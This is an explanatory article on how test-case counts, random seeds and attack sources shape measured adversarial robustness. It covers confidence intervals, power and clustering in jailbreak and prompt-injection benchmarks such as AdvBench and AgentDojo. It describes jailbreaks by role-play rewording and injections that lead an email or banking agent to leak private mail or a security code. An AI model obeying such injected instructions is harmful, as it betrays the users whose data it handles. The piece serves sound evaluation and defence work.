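# How test cases, random seeds and the source of attacks shape measured adversarial robustness

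## What a robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed. They first worked out the problems with measuring it this way on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. Most current work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

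A robustness test usually produces a single percentage. Developers and researchers cite it as evidence that one system is safer than another, or that a protective measure works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that these percentages often don't support such conclusions, because people use them to compare unlike things or because they measure something other than safety. A robustness score estimates a quantity that nobody observes directly, and which quantity it estimates depends on how the testers built the test.

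### Attacks and defences

An attack on an image classifier usually starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters it until the classifier gets it wrong. In a standard example, a vision system reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the altered input an adversarial example.

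The attacker has to work within a limit, since replacing the stop sign with a picture of a cat would not test robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, no single pixel may change by more than ε.

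Language models have a different kind of weakness. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help build a phishing website, which imitates a real site to steal passwords, but then help when the user rewrites the request as role-play.

Prompt injection works because a language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted material in the same stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a stranger's message, follows an instruction in it, and forwards private emails to the stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the user is the victim in such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is typically the attacker. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. According to *SoK: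 PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, jailbreaks are named for their goal and target, and injections for how they work. Tricking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor, for example, is an injection, but it breaks only the shop's rules and doesn't bypass the model's safety training.

A defence is anything a developer adds to make attacks fail. For image classifiers, the best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data. For language models, a defence may be further safety training or a filter, which is a separate program that blocks harmful incoming messages or outgoing answers. In the phishing example, a filter would succeed if it stopped the role-play version of the request before it reached the chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues caution that attackers can also target filters, and that a filter may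 fail on the same inputs as the model behind it.

### From single attacks to a percentage

Every test starts from attack goals, the outcomes an attacker wants from the system, such as an answer to one harmful request or a wrong label for one image. An attack generator (a program, a model or a group of people) turns these goals into attack inputs. A test case is one goal plus the input or procedure the tester applies to it.

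A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. In the notation of *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the judge receives the system's response and the original harmful request, and returns true if the response fulfils the request. It does not receive the disguised version, because the disguise may have changed the wording enough to hide the original intent.

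The attack success rate (ASR) follows by division:

ASR = (attack goals on which the judge finds a success) ÷ (attack goals tested)

A lower ASR means a stronger defence. The name is a little misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas a tester may allow fifty attempts at a goal and count the goal as lost if any one of them works. The ASR then depends partly on the number of attempts allowed.

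Work on image classifiers more often reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a higher figure means a stronger defence. Converting robust accuracy to ASR depends on which pictures the tester counts. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly before an attack, and the attack makes it mislabel 400 of those, robust accuracy is 500 in 1,000, or 50%. The ASR is 400 in 900, about 44%, if the tester counts only pictures that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and 50% if every picture that ends up mislabelled counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original picture correctly.

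Chance also affects the defence's training, the attack's search, the wording of a language model's answer and sometimes the judging. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that a tester can repeat a run, and changing the seed may change the score.

### The estimate and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tries two jailbreaking methods on one system and obtains an ASR of 0.65 for its own method and 0.40 for a rival. The team's method scored higher in those runs, but saying that it is better is a much larger claim. The researchers compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the two percentages to estimate survival in a wider population. Even a real difference in survival may not show which treatment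 is better, because side effects and cost may matter too.

Statisticians call the number calculated from a sample the estimate and the quantity in the population the estimand. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a publication on evaluation statistics in February 2026, makes the same distinction for ordinary tests of language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the selection of questions for the test adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

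For attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state the estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three components:

- A goal distribution, 𝒟, says which attack goals are of interest and how often each comes up. One possible choice is the mix of harmful requests that a deployed chatbot receives from real users.
- A success criterion, s, says which responses count as undesirable. If a company policy governs the matter, s is the ruling an expert would give on whether the response breaks the policy.
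- The conditions, 𝒞, cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, for instance whether the attacker can work on the target system itself or has to develop attacks on another model and carry them over.

Given a rule for combining attempts, these components define a probability, α: the chance that an attack made under 𝒞, on a goal drawn at random from 𝒟, meets criterion s. The ASR is an estimate of α. To compute it, the tester replaces 𝒟 with a finite list of goals and s with a judge, and either replacement can introduce error. The definition can also be poor. In the authors' example, a rule that counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable would be precise but would have nothing to do with safety.

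Comparing ASRs therefore has two requirements, which the paper presents as jointly sufficient. The first, conceptual coherence, means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement however many patients it enrolled, and so does a test that gives one attack hundreds of attempts and another only one. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also doubtful. A system may have a higher ASR on requests about adult content than on requests about crime because the adult-content requests were written to be easier. The comparison becomes reasonable when both sets of requests reflect what users actually send, because the two ASRs then estimate rates of bad behaviour in use.

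An attack success rate (ASR) has measurement validity if it measures the quantity it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were all meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Without any jailbreak, these requests had "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests on political activities, the reviewers found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two would not break it. Part of the ASR therefore reflects how the requests were labelled. Errors by the judge can also distort a score.

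Using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a benchmark's questions enter the training data for a system's next version, the new score no longer means what the old one did, even though the questions and scoring are unchanged. A confidence interval does not help, because it accounts only for sampling variation. How much this critique matters depends on how the score is used. Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, aims only to produce examples of failure. The critique does not apply to that work, because a single example can show that a failure is possible without any sampling theory.

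### Average robustness and worst-case robustness

The conditions on the attacker leave room for two quite different estimands. Average robustness concerns attacks drawn from a stated distribution, for example the outputs of a particular generator. Worst-case robustness concerns the strongest attacker whom the conditions permit. For a goal g drawn from 𝒟:

α(average) = probability that an attack drawn from the stated distribution succeeds on g

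α(worst) = probability that at least one permitted attack succeeds on g

If the distribution contains only permitted attacks, the worst-case figure is at least as high as the figure for randomly drawn attacks, and it can be much higher. For example, if each goal has 1,000 permitted wordings and exactly one gets past the defence, an attack drawn at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who can find the working one succeeds every time.

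For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of worst-case loss:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A tester can estimate the outer average by sampling pictures, and a few hundred or a few thousand random draws will often give a good estimate. The maximum is harder to estimate, because even that many randomly drawn changes may not include the worst one permitted.

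Testers cannot try every permitted change to an input unless the input is very small. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may move up to eight steps in either direction, the picture has 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore search for damaging changes, and they may find none either because the defence is strong or because the search was weak.

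The same problem arises without an attacker when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. The chance that a million random trials reveal even one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%, so a test of that size would rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails.

A finite test can refute a claim of worst-case robustness but cannot prove it. One successful permitted attack disproves the claim, but however many attacks fail, an untried one might succeed. Herley (2016) states in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show a computer system to be insecure, but no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure. Carlini and colleagues accordingly call robustness a "negative goal" and ask testers to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. Robust accuracy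 under any permitted attack is an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the figure.

For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can get round the asymmetry by establishing that no change smaller than ε will alter the label of a given picture. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but point out that such proofs cover only the pictures in the test set. They also reported in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than those with them.

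*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) takes a middle position, asking a classifier to withstand most permitted changes but letting it fail on a small proportion. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) returns to this work. For some classes of problem, this weaker demand needs no more training data than ordinary learning, while full worst-case robustness can need arbitrarily more. The standard seems sensible for disturbances that arise by chance, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for the changes that still cause failures.

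### No successes in sixty cases

The running example is an invented defence, a filter that reads every message sent to a chatbot and blocks those it classes as harmful. A team tunes the filter on attacks from its own generator, a language model that rewrites harmful requests in disguised form. It then tests the filter on a new batch of attacks from the same generator. The team runs these attacks under three seeds and reports 0 successes in 60 cases, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

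According to the judge, sixty particular attacks failed. These failures cannot establish the worst-case claim that no attack can get past the filter. Most readers will want a claim in between, that the filter stops nearly all attacks of some recognisable kind. How well the sixty failures support that claim depends on three choices the team made.

One choice is the set of test cases. The team used sixty, covering the harmful requests it had put on its list. Another is the number of random seeds. The team used three but did not say whether it ran twenty attack goals three times each or divided sixty goals among the seeds. The last is the source of the attacks. The team tested the filter on same-source attacks, which come from the generator that also supplied the attacks for tuning. It has no result for independent attacks, which come from a generator that played no part in building the filter.

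## How many test cases are enough

The filter team's 0 successes in 60 cases is a proportion, so its precision depends on the number of cases behind it. Suppose the filter has a true attack success rate p, the share of all attacks of the tested kind that would get past it, and that the sixty cases are independent random draws from those attacks. (Related cases and variation between seeds break this assumption, and usually make a result less precise than the formulas below suggest.) The number of successes k in n cases then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

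P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The measured ASR, p̂ = k/n, estimates p, and the standard error gives the typical size of the error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. For a given n, the error is largest when p is 50%. The total number of possible attacks does not appear in the formula, so sixty random draws estimate p about as precisely for a billion possible attacks as for a hundred thousand.

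The number of test cases needed depends on the claim. A tester may want to estimate a failure rate, show that it is below some limit, or show that one defence is better than another. A test large enough for one of these purposes can be far too small for another.

### Estimating a rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is calculated using p̂ in place of the unknown p. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

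Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of a test with 75 successes in 150 cases. The estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. A system with a true rate of 43% could plausibly produce this score, and so could one with a true rate of 57%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a language model's answers vary and real requests may not resemble the ones in the test.

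The same formula gives the number of cases needed for a chosen precision. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 points either way takes about 385 cases, and to within 1 point about 9,600. Image classifiers are easier to test at this scale. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has a test set of 10,000 images, but researchers often run slow attacks on only 1,000. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the margin is about 1 point either way with 10,000 images and about 3 points with 1,000. A claimed improvement of 2 points could therefore be distinguishable from chance on the full set but not on the smaller one.

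The textbook interval works well enough in the middle of the range but fails near 0% and 100%. With 0 successes in 60 cases, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 60 cases had established that the filter never fails. With 3 successes, the lower limit is −0.5%, an impossible rate. The lower limit falls below zero whenever p̂ is less than 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), which is 6.0% for 60 cases.

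*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate, using 80,000 simulated small tests with known true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 cases per test, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over all rates, and the intervals miss the true rate much more often when a defence is strong. If the true attack success rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 cases will contain no successful attacks, and each will give an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

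Two older intervals avoid the problem. The Wilson interval keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from the candidate p instead of from p̂. Solving for the limits gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or below the observed one. Its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or above it.

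| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 3 of 60 | −0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) also uses Wilson intervals in its audit of jailbreak defences, because several of the rates it reports are close to 0% or 100%. For a safety claim, the wider Clopper-Pearson interval is the more cautious choice. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson never differ by more than a percentage point in the table, but the textbook interval is badly wrong in the first two rows.

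### Bounding a rare failure

The filter team needs only an upper limit, so it can put the whole 5% allowance for error at that end. If the true rate is p, the probability that all sixty attacks fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The table gives 6.0% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The team can report an ASR below 4.9% with 95% confidence, for attacks like the ones it tested. A filter at that limit would let through 490 of every 10,000 such attacks. One success in the sixty attempts would have raised the upper limit to about 7.7%.

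There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n attack cases succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n. For sixty cases, this gives 5.0%, while the exact limit is 4.9%.

The rule also shows that a clean result on a small subset is weak evidence of robustness. *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 harmful questions by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes six on terrorism. If a judge scored each answer as a success or failure, a defence that withstood all six attacks could still have a true attack success rate of up to 39% on that topic. Bowyer and colleagues argue more generally that testers should not use the size of a whole benchmark to justify precision on its parts.

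The same calculation can start from a failure rate and give the number of failure-free cases a tester needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the term "false certification" for when a system with an unacceptable failure rate produces no failures in a test. Kaur, who works at a security company, calculates that keeping the probability of this below 5% takes 299 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

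Existing sets of harmful requests fall on both sides of these figures. The widely used AdvBench contains 520. Kaur calculates that a system that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, but a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance. Getting through AdvBench without a failure is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate.

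The 5% standard is a convention, and severe harms may call for a stricter one. Kaur derives a standard from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator considers it a hundred times worse, and initially thinks that an unacceptable failure rate and a rate half as high are equally likely. A test with no failures must then make the lower rate a hundred times as likely as the higher one. That takes 915 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

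### Telling two defences apart

Comparing two defences is usually harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a second filter faces the same 60 cases and lets 3 attacks through, giving it an ASR of 5%, compared with 0% for the first. If the two filters were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time. The second filter would have to let through at least 6 of the 60 attacks for the difference to be statistically significant under the usual tests, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time.

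A test's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. A common target is 80%. For two defences with true rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own sample, the number of cases needed per defence is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

At the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in one direction only, and 1.96 for a two-sided test. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

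Kaur applies this reasoning to a developer that claims to have halved a 1% failure rate. In simulations, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts detected the improvement 22.6% of the time, and one with 400 prompts, the size of the HarmBench set, detected it 18.7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per system in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided one, and the formula above reproduces both numbers. The detection rates are low because, with 520 prompts, the old system would fail about five times on average and the new one between two and three times, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

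These figures assume a failure rate of 1%, and Kaur concedes that published estimates of the true rates are sparse. A halving is much easier to detect if the starting rate is 8%. Four of the eight test sets in the audit had adequate power at that rate, but none did at 1%. Even at 1%, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, so AdvBench can be large enough to certify one system but much too small to show that another is twice as safe.

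Low power also affects published comparisons. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a claim by OpenAI researchers that their model o1 refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. They estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published graph. On 313 harmful requests, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004, where p is now the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good). On 250 harmless requests, the counts were 232 and 222, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.12). The public data supported only the claim about harmful requests, but Beyer and colleagues accept the overall finding because the OpenAI researchers also had larger internal tests.

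The significant result relied on an automatic judge, and more test cases would not have corrected that judge's bias. When people checked the answers to the harmful requests, the two models scored 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

### Running both defences on the same cases

The calculations so far are for two systems tested on separate samples. Testers usually run both systems on the same cases, which makes the comparison more precise. Some attack goals are hard for any attacker and others are easy, and comparing the systems case by case removes much of this shared variation.

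Let b be the number of cases in which the attack beats only the first defence, and c the number in which it beats only the second. Cases with the same outcome for both carry no information about which defence is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases that differ:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, although an exact binomial calculation is safer when few cases differ. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this test to compare how language models perform on the same 164 programming problems under different instructions.

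An unpaired test can miss a difference that a paired test would detect. In their audit, Pratap and colleagues ran 100 jailbreak prompts against each of six models, with and without various defences. One defence, SmoothLLM, alters a few characters in several copies of the incoming prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. It reduced the ASR on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%, and an unpaired test found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.32). But both conditions used the same prompts, so a paired test is appropriate. If the defence stopped seven attacks and let in no new ones, that test gives χ² = 49/7 = 7.0, and an exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.016. If it stopped 27 attacks and let in 20 others, χ² is only 49/47, or about 1.0. Both possibilities are consistent with the totals of 56 and 49, which is a good reason to publish the outcome for each prompt.

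If d is the share of cases on which the two defences differ, the smallest gap that a paired test will detect with 80% power is roughly

2.8 × √(d/n)

With 200 cases, telling two defences apart takes a gap of about 4.4 points if they differ on 5% of the cases, and about 13 points if they differ on 46%. For the same reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, found that a gain of 3.0 points between systems that rarely disagreed was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that disagreed more often.

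*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much pairing reduces the number of test cases needed, using 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer cases by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). This agrees with the textbook factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results. However, the leaderboard measured ordinary question answering. Two defences that work in different ways may fail on quite different attacks, which would lower ρ and so shrink the reduction.

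Comparing very low rates takes many prompts even with pairing. In the most favourable version of Kaur's example, the improved system fails on exactly half of the prompts that succeed against the old one and on no others, so the two systems differ on only 0.5% of prompts. An exact one-sided test needs at least five differing prompts to reach significance, and getting that many with 80% probability takes about 1,340 prompts. That is well below the 3,679 needed without pairing, but still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

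### The case for 200 cases

*GuidedBench* has 200 questions, and Huang and colleagues justify that number with a bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing cases from those already collected. They simulated tests of 10 to 200 questions, 1,000 times at each size, and measured the width of the resulting 95% intervals. The width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that, reaching an average of 6.21 points at 200. They argue that 200 questions give over 90% power to tell two jailbreak methods apart, because such methods typically differ by more than 10 points.

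For ordinary yes-or-no scores, the argument depends heavily on the rates being compared. The table gives the power of an unpaired, two-sided test with 200 cases per method.

| True rates | Gap | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | about 92% |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | about 81% |
| 30% and 40% | 10 points | about 56% |

When the two methods' rates are 30% and 40%, the test has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and reaching 90% power would take about 470 cases per method. Running both methods on the same 200 questions would also give 90% power if their outcomes differed on no more than about a fifth of them.

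The average interval is probably narrow for two reasons. First, most of the measured rates were low, with averages between 0.35% and 29.45% for the ten methods. For a yes-or-no score with 200 cases, a rate of about 5% gives an interval of 6.21 points, while a rate of 30% gives one more than twice as wide. Second, the judge gave partial credit for incomplete answers, which makes scores vary less than all-or-nothing marking does. The claim about typical gaps also doesn't fit the paper's results very well. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten methods, 22 differ by more than 10 points on average, but no method leads the next one down by that much, and the top two are 3.3 points apart. So 200 cases will separate the strongest methods from the weakest but may not rank neighbouring methods correctly.

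### The sizes researchers use, and why

According to Beyer and colleagues, the usual sets for jailbreak tests contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many papers use only part of a set. They found tests with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how researchers chose the prompts. A survey of 37 jailbreak papers by Huang and colleagues lists AdvBench subsets of 50, 64 and 100 prompts. More recently, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) also used a subset, with 100 prompts from HarmBench. For an attack success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way with 40 prompts, 10 with 100 and 8 with 159. Papers rarely report this margin. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found relevant statistical tests in only about 5% of the papers it reviewed on attack success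 rates.

Researchers use small tests mainly because attacks take so much computation. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, needs about 256,000 runs of the target model per prompt at its default settings. Attacking all of AdvBench would take about 133 million runs, against 13 million for a subset of 50 prompts. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, takes less computation but still needs up to 60 answers from each of the two models per prompt. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets let researchers with modest budgets try out ideas quickly, and that choosing cases carefully can help. In work they cite, 100 selected questions were enough to closely approximate language models' scores on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions.

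Small tests are also adequate for large effects, which makes it easier to show that an attack works than that a defence does. If an attack succeeds on all of 50 randomly chosen goals, its true success rate is above 94% with 95% confidence, which is enough to conclude that the defence has failed. If the defence withstands all 50 attacks, we can conclude only that its failure rate on such attacks is below about 6%, which is much weaker evidence for a system that may face thousands of attempts.

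Testing on a subset of prompts can save less work than it appears to. Researchers who want to compare a new method with a result on an unusual subset have to rerun the older methods on the same prompts, so Beyer and colleagues argue that subsampling shifts work onto later studies. They recommend using full sets where possible and fixed, published subsets otherwise.

Limited computing is a weaker reason for the filter team to use so few cases. For each case, its generator only has to rewrite a harmful request once and the filter only has to classify the result, so the team could run 299 cases with little more computing than it used for 60. It would be harder to find 299 cases that are different enough to count separately.

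## Which cases are in the suite

The filter team could build a suite of sixty test cases by writing sixty harmful requests and disguising each one once, or by writing twelve requests and disguising each in five wordings. The second suite has only twelve attack goals. If the filter detects one wording of a request for a phishing website, it will probably detect the other four, so those four results add less information than results on four new goals would.

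The choice of cases can also change the score. The ASR falls if the team adds more requests that its filter handles well, and it rises if the team includes harmless requests that the filter correctly lets through.

### Counting related cases

Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision as the clustered ones:

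n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the average number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the cases are effectively independent and n_eff equals n. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a cluster have the same outcome, and n_eff equals the number of clusters.

Twelve goals in five wordings each make 60 cases, but with ρ = 0.5 the effective size is 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20. Zero successes in 60 independent cases gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the true ASR. With an effective size of 20, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%.

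Kaur, who applies the formula to red-team suites, calls this use a first-order heuristic, because the formula describes the variance of an average and not the probability of seeing no successes. An exact binomial interval also requires a whole number of independent trials, which n_eff usually isn't. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal count next to one from a model of the clustering. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each cluster its own success rate. For the filter, with ρ still at 0.5, the upper limit under this model is about 10.6%, lower than 13.9% but more than twice 4.9%.

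The team cannot estimate ρ from its own test, because sixty identical outcomes contain no variation. It could use a value from a test of a weaker filter, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which the suite counts as twelve cases and the limit is 22.1%.

When some attacks do succeed, a tester can use clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

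SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on case i (1 for success, 0 for failure), and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases within the same cluster. When both cases in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose ten of the sixty attacks succeed, and those ten are all five wordings of each of two goals. The ordinary standard error is 4.8 points. The clustered standard error is 10.8 points, the same as for twelve independent cases.

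Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for clustering roughly tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so it resembles a suite of paraphrases. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which means its 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. The number of clusters alone is therefore not enough to work out how much information a suite contains.

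Clustered standard errors do not help the filter team, because with no successes every term in the formula is zero and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found that these standard errors are also unreliable in small clustered tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

### Shared templates and crossed tasks

Cases can also share a method of attack. If the team puts sixty different requests into one role-play template, the result may be a good estimate of how often that template works, but it contains very little information about other templates, however many requests the team adds.

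Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a suite with both kinds of overlap. It tests agents, language models that can use tools such as email or online banking, against prompt injection. Each case combines a user task, such as summarising the day's appointments, with an injected task, such as sending the user's security code to the attacker. The researchers paired every user task with every injected task in the same environment:

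| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals, and the main experiment delivered all of them with the same message template. Each goal appears in about 23 cases on average. If the correlation between cases with the same goal were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 195, and at 0.5 it would be about 52. These figures may be too high, because they ignore the correlation between cases that share a user task. Crossing goals with user tasks shows whether an injection works in many different situations, but it can't replace a wider range of goals.

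*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, compared two models on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each run under two fixed attacks. Injections succeeded in 7 of 64 runs against the first model and 16 of 64 against the second, a difference of 14.1 points. A textbook unpaired interval, which treats all the runs as independent, puts the difference between 1.0 and 27.1 points, which would make it significant. *CT0* instead used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, and its interval ran from 29.7 points in favour of the first model to 1.6 points in favour of the second. The first model's apparent advantage could therefore be due to chance.

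### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

Clusters are easy to see when a tester builds them on purpose, but they can also arise by accident. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) started its AdvBench set with 50 handwritten harmful requests and used a language model to produce more. Each time, the model was shown five of the handwritten requests and asked for ten new ones. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 requests containing the word "bomb" among the 520 in the final set. Many of these ask for the same thing in slightly different words.

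*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the repetition by scoring the similarity of every pair of requests. Over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold.

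These percentages cannot be converted directly into a value of ρ, because they depend on the threshold and similar text does not guarantee similar outcomes. But even a weak correlation would matter. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 independent prompts. AdvBench has far more prompts than that, but if they came in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1, the effective size would be only about 274.

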